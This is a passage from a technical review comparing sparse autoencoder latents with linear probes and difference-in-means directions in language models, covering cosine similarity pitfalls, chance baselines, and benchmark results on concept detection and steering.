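where the means are over inputs. This measure comes closest to what the network does with a feature. It is no help with information that the network holds but does not use, and it can equate latents that represent different things. Latents for Paris and for baguettes, for instance, might both make the word "French" more likely. A probe poses a further problem because it has no decoder. Someone who wants to remove "the probe's feature" has to decide which vector to subtract, and the probe's own weights may be a poor choice.

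### Vectors that read and vectors that write

An SAE encoder vector and a probe's weight vector both read from an activation, while a decoder vector writes to the reconstruction. A difference in means is also naturally a writing vector because it describes a change in the activation, but researchers can use it to read too.

Even a single latent's encoder and decoder vectors can point in different directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that the cosine between them averages about 0.8 in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and falls to about 0.55 in early layers. In SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine is well below the Gemma values. A probe could therefore match a latent's encoder closely and its decoder only loosely, or the reverse.

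*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains part of the gap. Transformer activations cluster around a dominant average direction. If an encoder vector pointed near that direction, its latent would fire on almost every input, which training for sparsity discourages. Encoder vectors are therefore nearly at right angles to the average activation. Sparsity doesn't constrain decoder vectors in this way. Zhang and Wang conclude that the encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it represents, so they compare decoders when looking for duplicate latents.

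A comparison should therefore match a probe with an encoder and a difference in means with a decoder. A probe that uses the MLP's input can only be compared with a transcoder's encoder vectors, because the decoder vectors are not in that space.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a series of directions that runs from a probe-like direction to the difference in means. They used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer the network by adding the direction to its activations. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection. The same separation appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

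### How a low cosine can hide agreement

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The average activation is (1, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent, so the difference in means is (1, 0). In both cases, each coordinate has variance 1 and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.9.

The second coordinate carries no information about the concept on its own. But it rises and falls with the noise in the first coordinate, so a probe can use it to cancel that noise. The best linear probe multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ within each class:

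w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.9)

The probe's score, h₁ − 0.9h₂, has the same gap between the classes as h₁ alone, but its variance within each class is 0.19 instead of 1. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.95. The cosine between the probe and the difference in means is 1/√1.81 = 0.74, even though both came from the same concept and the same data. If the two classes are equally common, the correlation between their scores is only 0.59, because the difference-in-means score contains noise that the probe removes.

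Brain researchers have long faced this problem. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call a reading vector a filter and a writing vector a pattern. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best filter subtracts the second sensor from the first, so both get weights of equal size. Someone who read the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the signal is present at both sensors. In another example, the classes differ only in the first coordinate but the best filter is (1, 2), so the cosine between the filter and the class difference is 0.45.

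Haufe and colleagues show how to convert a filter into a pattern by multiplying it by the covariance of the data. With the within-class covariance from the two-coordinate example,

Σw = (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0)

which points exactly along the difference in means. The covariance of all the data gives the same direction, with a first entry of 0.44 instead of 0.19 if the classes are equally common. Sadeghi and Becker derive the general result: for the optimal probe of this type, the pattern is always proportional to the difference in means.

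However, the match after conversion is not evidence for the feature, because algebra guarantees it for any labels, including random ones. The conversion shows that a cosine of 0.74 was no reason to think the methods had found different features, but it doesn't make their agreement independent confirmation.

In real networks the relation is less exact. An activation has thousands of entries, and researchers often have fewer labelled examples than that, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and they must regularise it. Training a logistic probe can also produce a different direction from the one the formula gives. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that filters and patterns diverge on simulated activations, and warns that filters are also sensitive to regularisation and random seeds, especially when data are scarce. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language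 Models* (2026) shows a case like the two-coordinate example, in which the two classes overlap considerably along the difference in means but a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

The cosine also depends on the units, even when the probe's scores stay the same. Suppose all the values of the second coordinate are doubled. The difference in means is still (1, 0), but the probe's second weight must be halved to keep the scores the same, so the probe becomes (1, −0.45) and the cosine rises to 0.91. If the values are halved instead, the probe becomes (1, −1.8) and the cosine falls to 0.49. In coordinates where the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction, the probe and the difference in means point in the same direction.

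Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an invertible change of coordinates A turns a writing vector v into Av and a reading vector w into A⁻ᵀw. Although a computer stores both as lists of numbers, they are different kinds of mathematical object, and a cosine between them has no meaning until someone chooses a way of measuring angles. Yao and colleagues show that no fixed choice works for the queries and keys inside an attention block, because the coordinates there can change without affecting anything the network computes. That argument does not apply to the residual stream, where researchers usually compare probes with SAEs. A cosine there can be meaningful, but a low one between a probe and a decoder is weak evidence of disagreement.

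Noise lowers the cosine further. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) divides the topics in a dataset into halves and estimates a concept's direction from each. For English text in a model labelled E2B, the differences in means from the two halves agreed at 0.858 on average, but the probe weights agreed at only 0.516. So two probes for the same concept, trained in the same way, can have a cosine of about 0.5. If a probe from one half and a difference in means from the other were aiming at exactly the same direction, noise alone would bring their expected cosine down to about √(0.858 × 0.516) = 0.67. (This assumes that the noise in the two estimates is independent.)

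These figures help in reading results like those in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025), which compares SAE steering vectors with differences in means. The cosine is 0.46 for instructions to answer in German and 0.52 for Italian. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which compares how language models encode words they read and words they write, recommends comparing any similarity score with the scores for unrelated codes and for identical ones. The similarity between repeated estimates of the same direction gives a realistic ceiling, and the floor depends on how many candidates the researchers searched.

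### How a high match can be luck

Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and a common size for its SAEs is 16,384 latents. If an SAE had learned nothing and its vectors pointed in independent, uniformly random directions, the cosine between one vector and a given concept direction would average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√2304, or about 0.021. The highest of the 16,384 cosines would typically be about 0.08, which is four standard deviations above zero, or 0.09 if a vector pointing the opposite way also counts as a match. A cosine of 0.46 is far higher than chance would produce under these assumptions.

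The standard is too lenient because activations are not spread evenly across directions. If the concept direction and all the latents were confined to the same 200 dimensions, the best random match would have a cosine of about 0.27. A shared component also raises the cosine between unrelated vectors. If two vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with the average activation but are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.25. A difference in means is less affected by this because the subtraction removes what the classes share.

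A researcher can estimate a more realistic floor by shuffling the labels, recomputing the difference in means and finding its best match in the dictionary. The result still depends on the actual SAE and the geometry of the activations, but not on the concept, because the shuffled labels no longer track it.

High cosines can also come from the random values that training starts with. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) follows the training of an SAE with 2,048 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open language model with 768-entry activations. After one-to-one matching, the final decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.895 with their own random starting values, while the best of 2,048 independent random vectors would reach only about 0.12. Because the decoder vectors had barely moved, matching them between stages of training gave cosines near 1 throughout, even when the latents' firing patterns were unrelated.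 The paper therefore matches latents by their firing patterns.

Firing has its own problem with luck. In the AxBench set-up described earlier, Wu and colleagues had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples per concept and kept the latent with the highest AUROC. Suppose that none of 16,384 latents had anything to do with the concept, that they were independent of one another, and that their scores were continuous, so that no two examples tied. Each latent's AUROC would then average 0.5, with a standard deviation of

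√((72 + 72 + 1) / (12 × 72 × 72)) = 0.048

The best of them would typically reach an AUROC of about 0.69 on those 144 examples, so even in pure noise, a search of this size would find a latent that might look like a weak but real detector. An AUROC of 0.95 is more than nine standard deviations above 0.5, and chance could not plausibly produce it in such a search.

Real latents do not meet these assumptions. Many are correlated, so the search has fewer distinct candidates, but the best of even 1,000 independent latents would still reach an AUROC of about 0.65. Sparsity has a larger effect. A latent that fires on only 14 of the 144 examples scores the other 130 at zero. Even if all 14 are positive, its AUROC cannot exceed 0.60, because most comparisons between a positive and a negative example are ties. This also limits the AUROC of a latent that fires only on the concept but misses most examples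 of it.

Sparsity makes high correlations between latents more likely to arise by chance. If two latents each fire only once in the sample, and on the same token, their correlation is 1. *SharedSAE* (2026), which looks for common latents in different language models, only considers matches in which both latents fire at least ten times. It also includes tokens on which only one of them fires, since dropping those would hide real disagreements. As a control, it finds the best-correlated partner for each latent in separately trained SAEs and lets several latents share a partner, which gives an upper limit for any one-to-one matching.

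The simplest protection is to choose the latent on one set of examples and score it on another. An uninformative latent then has an expected AUROC of 0.5, no matter how many candidates it was chosen from. With 72 new examples of each class, its score would fall between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of cases. But new examples from the same source don't protect against a confound, because the confound will be in both sets.

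One can also shuffle the labels many times, repeat the whole search each time and record the best score. The real result then has to beat the best scores from the shuffled searches. This accounts for ties and correlated latents because every shuffle uses the same activations. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) uses this test for a search over 1,089 locations in a language model. It also chooses locations on three prompt templates and scores them on a fourth. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a tool for finding biologically relevant features in DNA and RNA sequences, tests all its features together against 100,000 shuffles.

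A permutation test needs to repeat the search every time the labels are shuffled. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measures the false positive rate when researchers choose the best of eight models on data with no signal. The rate was 24% when they shuffled the labels for the chosen model only, and 4% when they repeated the choice for every shuffle. A search over SAE features involves far more than eight candidates.

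Neither precaution shows that a match is specific. In one test comparing transcoders with SAEs, even individual neurons scored high on word pairs they did not specifically represent.

### When the measures come apart

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two latents' decoders places no limit on how similarly they fire, and vice versa. They measure firing with an uncentred correlation:

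mean(zⱼ zₖ) / √(mean(zⱼ²) × mean(zₖ²))

Two small examples prove that decoder cosine and firing similarity can disagree completely. In one, every activation is a multiple of the same vector g. The first latent fires when the multiple is at most 2, and the second fires when it is greater than 2. Both have g as their decoder vector, so their cosine is 1, but they never fire together, so their firing similarity is 0. In the other, every activation is a multiple of g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. One latent has g₁ as its decoder vector and the other has g₂. They always fire together and equally strongly, so their firing similarity is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0. In both examples, the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, so better reconstruction wouldn't resolve the mismatch.

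Less extreme versions arise when SAEs split a feature into different numbers of latents. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for a feature, and another splits it into four latents that share its decoder vector and each account for a quarter of its activity, measured by average squared activation. Each of the four has a decoder cosine of 1 with the first SAE's latent but a firing similarity of only √(1/4) = 0.5.

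Effects add a further complication. If the output responds linearly to the activation, the effect similarity is the firing similarity multiplied by a cosine:

effect similarity = firing similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The matrix J describes how the output responds to a change in the activation, so the second factor compares the decoder vectors after the rest of the network has acted on them. Suvorikova and colleagues use this to construct two latents with almost parallel decoder vectors and opposite effects. Let u and v be unit vectors at right angles, and let the decoder vectors point along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v. The cosine between them is 0.98. But if u has no effect on the output, the latents affect it only through their small components along v, which have opposite signs. Real networks aren't linear, so the formula is approximate and works best for small changes.

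The formula also implies that two latents that never fire together have an effect similarity of zero, even if each would have the same effect in the other's place. Zhang and Wang found a pair in Pythia-160M that comes close to this. One latent fires on definite articles ("the") and the other on possessives such as "whose". In their sample, one fired 316 times and the other 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The cosine similarity was 0.21 between their encoder vectors and 0.74 between their decoder vectors.

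Zhang and Wang then added each decoder vector to the activations at the same positions in 18 prompts where neither latent was firing. Both additions tended to make the word "aim" more likely, and their effects on the output had a cosine similarity of 0.943. On natural text, removing these latents would seldom change the output at the same positions, so the effect similarity defined by Suvorikova and colleagues would be low. Whether the two have "the same effect" therefore depends on whether we compare what each latent does where it normally fires or what its decoder would do anywhere. This result covers one pair and one type of prompt, but in the wider study, 21.5% of pairs of latents with similar decoders fired at largely separate positions.

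A latent's decoder vector can even match a feature when the latent hardly ever fires. In a TopK SAE, only a limited number of latents can be active at once. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that training can move a latent's decoder vector to the right direction while another latent is usually active in its place. Comparing decoders would count this feature as recovered, but using the latent as a detector would find almost nothing. In that paper's two SAEs, a latent's cosine with its target direction had a correlation of 0.66 with how specific the effect of removing the latent was. The cosine was therefore informative about effects, but not enough to replace measuring them.

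Decoder cosine can still be useful for trained SAEs, because the proofs show only that similarity in direction and similarity in firing can differ, not how often they do. Zhang and Wang had a language model write an explanation of each latent from texts that activate it strongly, then measured how similar the explanations were in meaning. Latents with more similar decoders tended to have more similar explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.42. Because the explanations are based on firing, this is evidence that the two kinds of similarity usually go together, though the correlation is moderate. Some of the scatter may come from poor explanations.

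A high cosine also appears to be more informative than a low one. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, studied how latents in one layer of Pythia-160M contribute to latents in the next. They grouped latents in threes, with one in the residual stream before the layer, one in the MLP's output and one in the residual stream afterwards. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and checked whether the last latent changed by at least two of its standard deviations. It did in 14.5% of the 262,735 groups, but in 70.2% of those where the MLP latent and the last latent had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

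Yet in 88.0% of the groups with a strong effect, neither of the earlier latents had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the last one. In Gemma 3 4B the figure was 53.6%, although Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked groups there. Two latents can be causally linked without being the same feature, so these figures do not give an error rate for matching features. But they suggest that a researcher who treats a cosine below 0.7 as proof that two latents are unrelated will often be wrong.

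## Sparse autoencoders tested against supervised probes

Because a low cosine between a probe and a latent is weak evidence of disagreement, most studies that set SAEs against probes compare firing instead. The SAE's score for a text can come from one latent or from a small classifier trained on several:

score = b + Σ uᵢ zᵢ, summed over the latents i in a set S

The labels determine the weights uᵢ and the bias b. Using a single latent in S tests whether the SAE has a unit for the concept, using a few tests whether a small combination of units is enough, and using every latent tests whether the dictionary as a whole still holds the information. An SAE can fail the single-latent test but pass when S contains every latent.

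### One latent

The AxBench benchmark ought to favour SAEs. Wu and colleagues took its concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents, so every concept comes with a latent that supposedly detects it. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The test passages include hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, one might be about a bank that lends money.

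| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen by labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The latent that matched the description had an average AUROC of only 0.695, far below difference in means or a linear probe. When Wu and colleagues instead picked the latent with the best AUROC on the training passages, the score rose to 0.917. They scored the chosen latent on different passages, so luck in the search can't explain the rise. The SAE therefore usually had a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, but it often wasn't the one whose description named the concept.

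One reason is that the descriptions are unreliable. Language models write them, and Wu and colleagues point out that these descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract themes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent that identified Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

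The word-count classifier's result is more worrying. It applies logistic regression to the word counts of a passage and never sees the network's activations, yet it does almost exactly as well as the best SAE latent. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical biases in the passages, which a language model wrote. If a probe and a latent both detect a concept in these passages with an AUROC above 0.9, they may both be responding to a few words that often accompany the concept. Their agreement doesn't rule this out, because two detectors of the same words would also agree.

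Translation can be a better test of what a latent detects. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, the classifier has to recognise whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent in Gemma 2 9B did this with an AUROC of 0.99, which fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one. On English sentences, this latent would have agreed almost perfectly with a good probe for living rooms, but the agreement would not have shown that the latent detects an English phrase. The Golden Gate Bridge latent was less narrow and also responded to the bridge in other languages.

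*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1* (Jedryszek, Xie et al., 2026) made a similar comparison in a network that predicts the 3D structure of proteins. Boltz-1 has a trunk, which processes the protein's sequence, and a diffusion module, which generates its atoms' positions. Parts of a protein chain coil into helices or stretch into strands, and a standard algorithm can label each residue (one link of the chain) from the geometry, so the labels don't depend on how anyone words a description.

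In the trunk, a linear probe detected helices with an F1 of 0.85, and the best of 2,048 latents scored 0.73. For strands, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. The latents scored lower despite having an advantage, because the researchers chose and scored each latent on the same proteins but scored the probe on held-out ones. Single latents identified a residue's amino acid much better than single neurons did, with an F1 of about 0.86 compared with 0.36. Across all the concepts, however, the best latent beat the best neuron by only about 0.03 in the trunk and did no better in the diffusion module.

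Some of the shortfall comes from how researchers build SAEs. An encoder computes eᵢ · h, which is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine between them. A latent can therefore fire just because the activation is long, even though many networks rescale activations to a standard length before each block reads them. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace the usual score with

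sᵢ = g ‖h‖ᵃ cos(eᵢ, h) + bᵢ

where h is first centred, and training sets the scale g and the exponent a. With a = 1, this is the usual score apart from its scale. With a = 0, the length of the activation has no effect. In the open model Qwen3-8B, training settled on a value of about 0.26. The new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the standard one, but the accuracy of the best single latent rose from 0.667 to 0.808, averaged over eight classification datasets. A version with a separate exponent for each latent reached 0.813.

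To find the cause, Naihin and Stambler matched latents between the standard and new SAEs. Two latents matched if their firing had a correlation of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.7. Only 8,661 of the standard SAE's 64,450 working latents had a match. When both SAEs could use only these shared latents, the difference in accuracy shrank from about 15 percentage points to 2. The new SAE's advantage therefore came mostly from latents that the standard one lacked. Much of the standard SAE's dictionary consisted of latents that fire mainly on long activations.

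The improvement was only 3.4 points in Gemma 2 2B, and the standard SAE was better at detecting sentiment. An SAE that outperforms another SAE may still perform worse than a probe. But both conditions used the same network and labels, so an SAE can fail to learn a latent for a feature that the network has.

A method that misses most concepts can still provide good confirmation if it has few false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a search for a single latent succeeds for 30% of the concepts a network represents and 5% of those it doesn't. If the probability that the network represents a concept starts at 0.5, a successful search raises it to 0.86, but a failed search lowers it only to 0.42. The word counts and the English-only latent are reasons to doubt that false alarms are this rare when all the test texts come from one source.

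### A few latents

A concept may correspond to several latents, each representing one part of it. In theory, a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to overfit than one that can use thousands of activation entries. If so, SAE probes should have an advantage when training data are scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or unlike the test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline appeared on a front page, and whether one sentence logically follows from another. For each text, they took the activation at the last token from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and passed it through an SAE. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity differed between positive and negative examples, then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. The competing methods used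 the raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With many SAEs to choose from, one might beat the baselines on a given test set by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose the method with the highest validation AUROC for each task, then recorded its AUROC on the test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the candidates, so the difference measures what SAE probes add to the other methods.

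With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks. The average test score fell slightly because the SAE probes that scored best on the validation data did a little worse on the test data, on average, than the methods they replaced.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting, even under conditions that should have suited them. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half the training labels. Flipped labels make validation data unreliable for choosing a method, so for that test they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In some conditions, the selection procedure did choose SAE probes for as many as 40 tasks. The researchers also replicated their core results in Llama 3.1 8B.

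For eight tasks, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language or having altered names. SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these texts, possibly because some of their latents tracked accidental features of the training data. The researchers asked a language model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task, then removed the less relevant ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the loss from changing the texts. The main problem was apparently that even relevant latents, such as the living-room latent in French, did not carry over to the changed texts.

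An earlier report from Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum activity over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of 60 datasets. The share of datasets on which an SAE probe outperformed the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had used the maximum of each activation entry across tokens, which works poorly because individual entries usually have no meaning of their own.

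The researchers therefore built a baseline that could also use every token. It learns one vector, q, to decide how much each token counts and another, v, to score it:

score = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ · v), where αₜ = exp(hₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ · q)

With this baseline available, the SAE probes' win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. That drop represents only about half a dozen datasets, so the exact percentages matter little. But much of the latents' apparent advantage had come from giving the SAE probe more text.

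In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked more closely at one concept, whether a user's request to a chat model has a harmful purpose. They trained probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on two sets, one from the same sources and one of 3,850 requests from different sources. The second set included harmful requests that look innocent and innocent ones that look harmful. A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was essentially perfect on both sets, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the second.

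In the original SAE, no single latent could fit even the training examples well. An SAE probe needed between 5 and 20 latents to classify requests from the familiar sources almost perfectly, and it did clearly worse on requests from other sources. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought a probe on the full activation would be more likely to rely on accidents of the training data.

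Smith and colleagues also considered whether the SAE lacked suitable latents because its training text contained no real conversations with the model. Further training on conversations closed about half of the gap, and the best single latent then performed nearly as well as the linear probe in some cases. The SAE had also helped the linear probe indirectly. They had used its latents to find and remove misleading differences between the harmful and harmless training requests, which the linear probe might otherwise have learned and then done worse on new sources.

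Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour may have very few positive examples but plenty of negative ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this situation with several kinds of probe, including SAE probes. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. With 1 to 10 positive examples, training on 1,750 negatives instead of only as many negatives as positives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives gave no gain. A comparison that uses only a few examples of each class may therefore underrate how well probes perform with the data a real monitor would have.

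Tyagi and Heimersheim gave their SAE probes 1,024 latents, far too many to test whether a few units are enough. But when a language model wrote extra spam emails for training, the SAE probes kept improving even when the expanded set was 10 or 20 times the original size. The gains for linear probes levelled off, and a method based on cosine similarity to the class averages became much worse.

### The whole dictionary

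When Jedryszek and colleagues trained a probe on all the latents of their Boltz-1 SAEs, it recovered most of what single latents had missed. It reached about 97% of the F1 of a probe on the raw activations in the trunk and about 82% in the diffusion module. The trunk SAE therefore keeps most of the linearly readable information about strands, even though no single latent detects them well. The neutrino study found the same for how line-like an event is.

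Smith and colleagues instead trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ. Its AUROC was 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activation for requests from familiar sources, and 0.048 lower for requests from new sources. The drop of 0.048, from 0.999, raises the chance that a harmless request scores higher than a harmful one from about 0.1% to about 5%. After further training of the SAE on conversations, the drop on new sources was 0.039.

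Probing the reconstruction is a stricter test than probing all the latents. For a probe with weight vector w,

w · ĥ = w · c + Σᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

So this is a probe on the latents in which each weight uᵢ must equal w · dᵢ. With enough training data, a probe with unconstrained weights can match it and may do better. The loss of 0.048 shows that the SAE's reconstruction discards something useful, but a probe on all the latents might lose less.

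It may seem that SAE probes are bound to lose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer this as an explanation of the detection results: a reconstruction contains strictly less information than the original activation. But a linear probe can't use all the information in an activation. Suppose a concept is present when the activation's value x along some direction is close to 1, and absent when x is below 0 or above 2. No linear probe on x can isolate the concept, but a linear probe on three latents can:

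ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2)

This equals 1 at x = 1 and 0 whenever x is below 0 or above 2. An SAE probe can therefore beat a linear probe in principle, because the latents are nonlinear functions of the input. It rarely does so on real tasks, but that is an empirical result about current SAEs and these concepts.

### Steering changes the order

Wu and colleagues also used each method's vector to steer the models. For each concept, they added the vector to the activations while the model responded to ten ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

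Difference in means again steered better than the SAE latents and the probe, but this time the probe was the worst of these methods. The latent chosen by description steered slightly better than the one chosen by labels, even though it was a much worse detector. None of these vectors steered the models well. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, compared with 0.239 for difference in means.

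The probe's fall is less surprising because its weights are a reading vector, while the SAE steers with its decoder vector. But probes don't always steer worse than latents. In Boltz-1, adding the probe direction for coil (the irregular stretches of a protein) increased the amount of coil in the predicted structures, while the best coil latent had no such effect. Probe directions that detect a structure can also fail to steer toward it. The strand direction detected strands in held-out proteins with an F1 of 0.78, but adding it did not produce more strands at any of the 13 layers tested. Jedryszek and colleagues suspect that the trunk carries strand pairing in a separate representation of pairs of residues, which their edits could not reach.

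### What the gap means

After their results on harmful intent, Smith and colleagues made basic research on SAEs a lower priority. They concluded that current SAEs do not find the concepts needed for an important task, even though a linear probe finds a useful direction. They were less sure why, but suspected a mixture of causes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may have learned the right concepts messily, for instance through absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. Some of the necessary directions may be missing. Or the SAE may represent misleading patterns as clearly as relevant ones, which would give a sparse probe no basis for selecting the relevant ones.

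Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that sparse probing does not test whether SAEs represent concepts crisply or completely. Even if an SAE perfectly decomposed activations into parts people understand, a probe on a few of those parts might not generalise better than a linear probe on the full activation. Marks argued that the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts, which is not specifically a claim about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly conceded that even the network's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage on their benchmark.

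A simple calculation supports this. Suppose a concept is weakly correlated with each of 200 latents, all of which represent real features perfectly. When the concept is present, each latent's mean rises by 0.3 standard deviations. If the latents are otherwise independent and normally distributed, a single latent has an AUROC of 0.58, a sum of 20 has an AUROC of 0.83, and a sum of all 200 reaches 0.999. A probe limited to 20 latents therefore performs much worse than one that uses all 200, even though the SAE has no defect.

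A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that SAEs only needed to come close to the linear probe, not beat it. A large gap, they argued, implies that the SAE has not found the right concepts, which could be because harmful intent is not one of the network's concepts or because the SAE is poor. The reply is convincing if the network has a single feature for harmful intent, since an SAE that had captured it cleanly would have a latent that worked nearly as well as the probe. If the network has no such feature, the calculation above applies, and the gap is weak evidence of a fault in the SAE.

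Peng and colleagues think the comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. In detection and steering, someone specifies the concept in advance. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concepts matter. In one study they describe, researchers trained an SAE on representations of news headlines, selected latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe those latents. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or direct prompting of a language model. An unreliable latent does less harm here because, once researchers have used it to find a concept, they can label the headlines for that concept directly.

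Peng and colleagues accept that some people will consider known concepts more important, and they don't rule out SAEs becoming competitive on those concepts. Their argument is about when to use SAEs, and it is compatible with any explanation of why a particular latent is missing. It also suggests a sensible way to combine the methods. Researchers could use an SAE to find a candidate concept, then test it with a probe on newly labelled texts, where success would be evidence because the probe could fail.

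AxBench comes close to this arrangement, since it took its concepts from descriptions of latents and its probes detected them with an average AUROC of 0.940. The probes' success is evidence that the activations carry information about the described concepts, but it does little to confirm that the descriptions fit the latents, which themselves averaged only 0.695. Much of that information may concern individual words, because a classifier based on word counts scored 0.914.

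The human labels may also differ from the network's concept. A commenter in the discussion with Marks imagined that an SAE had found a feature for "schmarmful intent", which nearly coincides with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. Suppose the two differ on 2% of positive and 2% of negative training examples, but on 10% of each in a new test set. Even a latent that fires exactly when the network's concept is present would then have an AUROC of 0.98 on the training set and 0.90 on the new one. A linear probe can use other directions to correct for the difference.

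Labels can also be wrong simply because they are incomplete. When Jedryszek and colleagues scored helix detection against a database of experimentally confirmed annotations instead of the geometric labels, the probe's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.41. The database leaves most residues unlabelled, and about 90% of the apparent false positives were residues that the geometric method classifies as helices.

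In the DeepMind experiment, the linear probe's success on new sources makes it unlikely that the labels were arbitrary or badly inconsistent. The network's activations reliably distinguish harmful requests as the benchmarks define them. But a linear probe can combine many features, so its success does not show that the network has a single feature for that definition.

### Experiments that could settle the dispute

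One way to test whether the human labels are responsible for the gap is to replace them with something the network itself determines. The commenter who proposed "schmarmful intent" suggested using the model's activations partway through a request to predict whether it will refuse. If a single latent does nearly as well as a linear probe on refusals but much worse on human labels, the labels probably explain much of the gap. If it trails the probe by as much on refusals as on human labels, the labels are a less likely explanation. The result would still need careful interpretation, because refusal may itself depend on many features.

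As a related precaution, Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails for which the network's own yes-or-no answer about spam agreed with the label. Comparing a latent with a linear probe before and after such filtering would show how much of the gap between them comes from cases where people and the network disagree.

Testing Marks's argument requires a network whose features researchers already know, and Kantamneni and colleagues suggest small models trained on board games. Researchers could train a sparse probe on the true features instead of SAE latents, then compare it with a linear probe on data from a new source. If the sparse probe lost, an SAE probe's loss to a linear probe would not by itself count against the SAE. If it won, the failures of SAE probes on similar tasks would point to faults in the SAEs.

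Researchers can test whether the SAE causes the shortfall by improving it while keeping the network and labels the same. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap in the DeepMind study, and Naihin and Stambler's change to the encoder produced much better single latents in Qwen3-8B. At least part of the single-latent shortfall therefore comes from the SAEs. But newer designs do not always help. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE architectures in Gemma 2 2B and found a slight upward trend in probing performance that was not statistically significant.

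## Agreement that comes from shared data and labels

A latent and a probe can agree on labelled texts because of an unintended difference between the positive and negative examples. If the positive examples happen to be longer, or to end differently, a latent and a probe that detect only length or punctuation will both appear to detect the concept. The network probably does hold information about length and punctuation, so both methods may have found something real in it, but not the labelled concept.

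### Full stops and question marks

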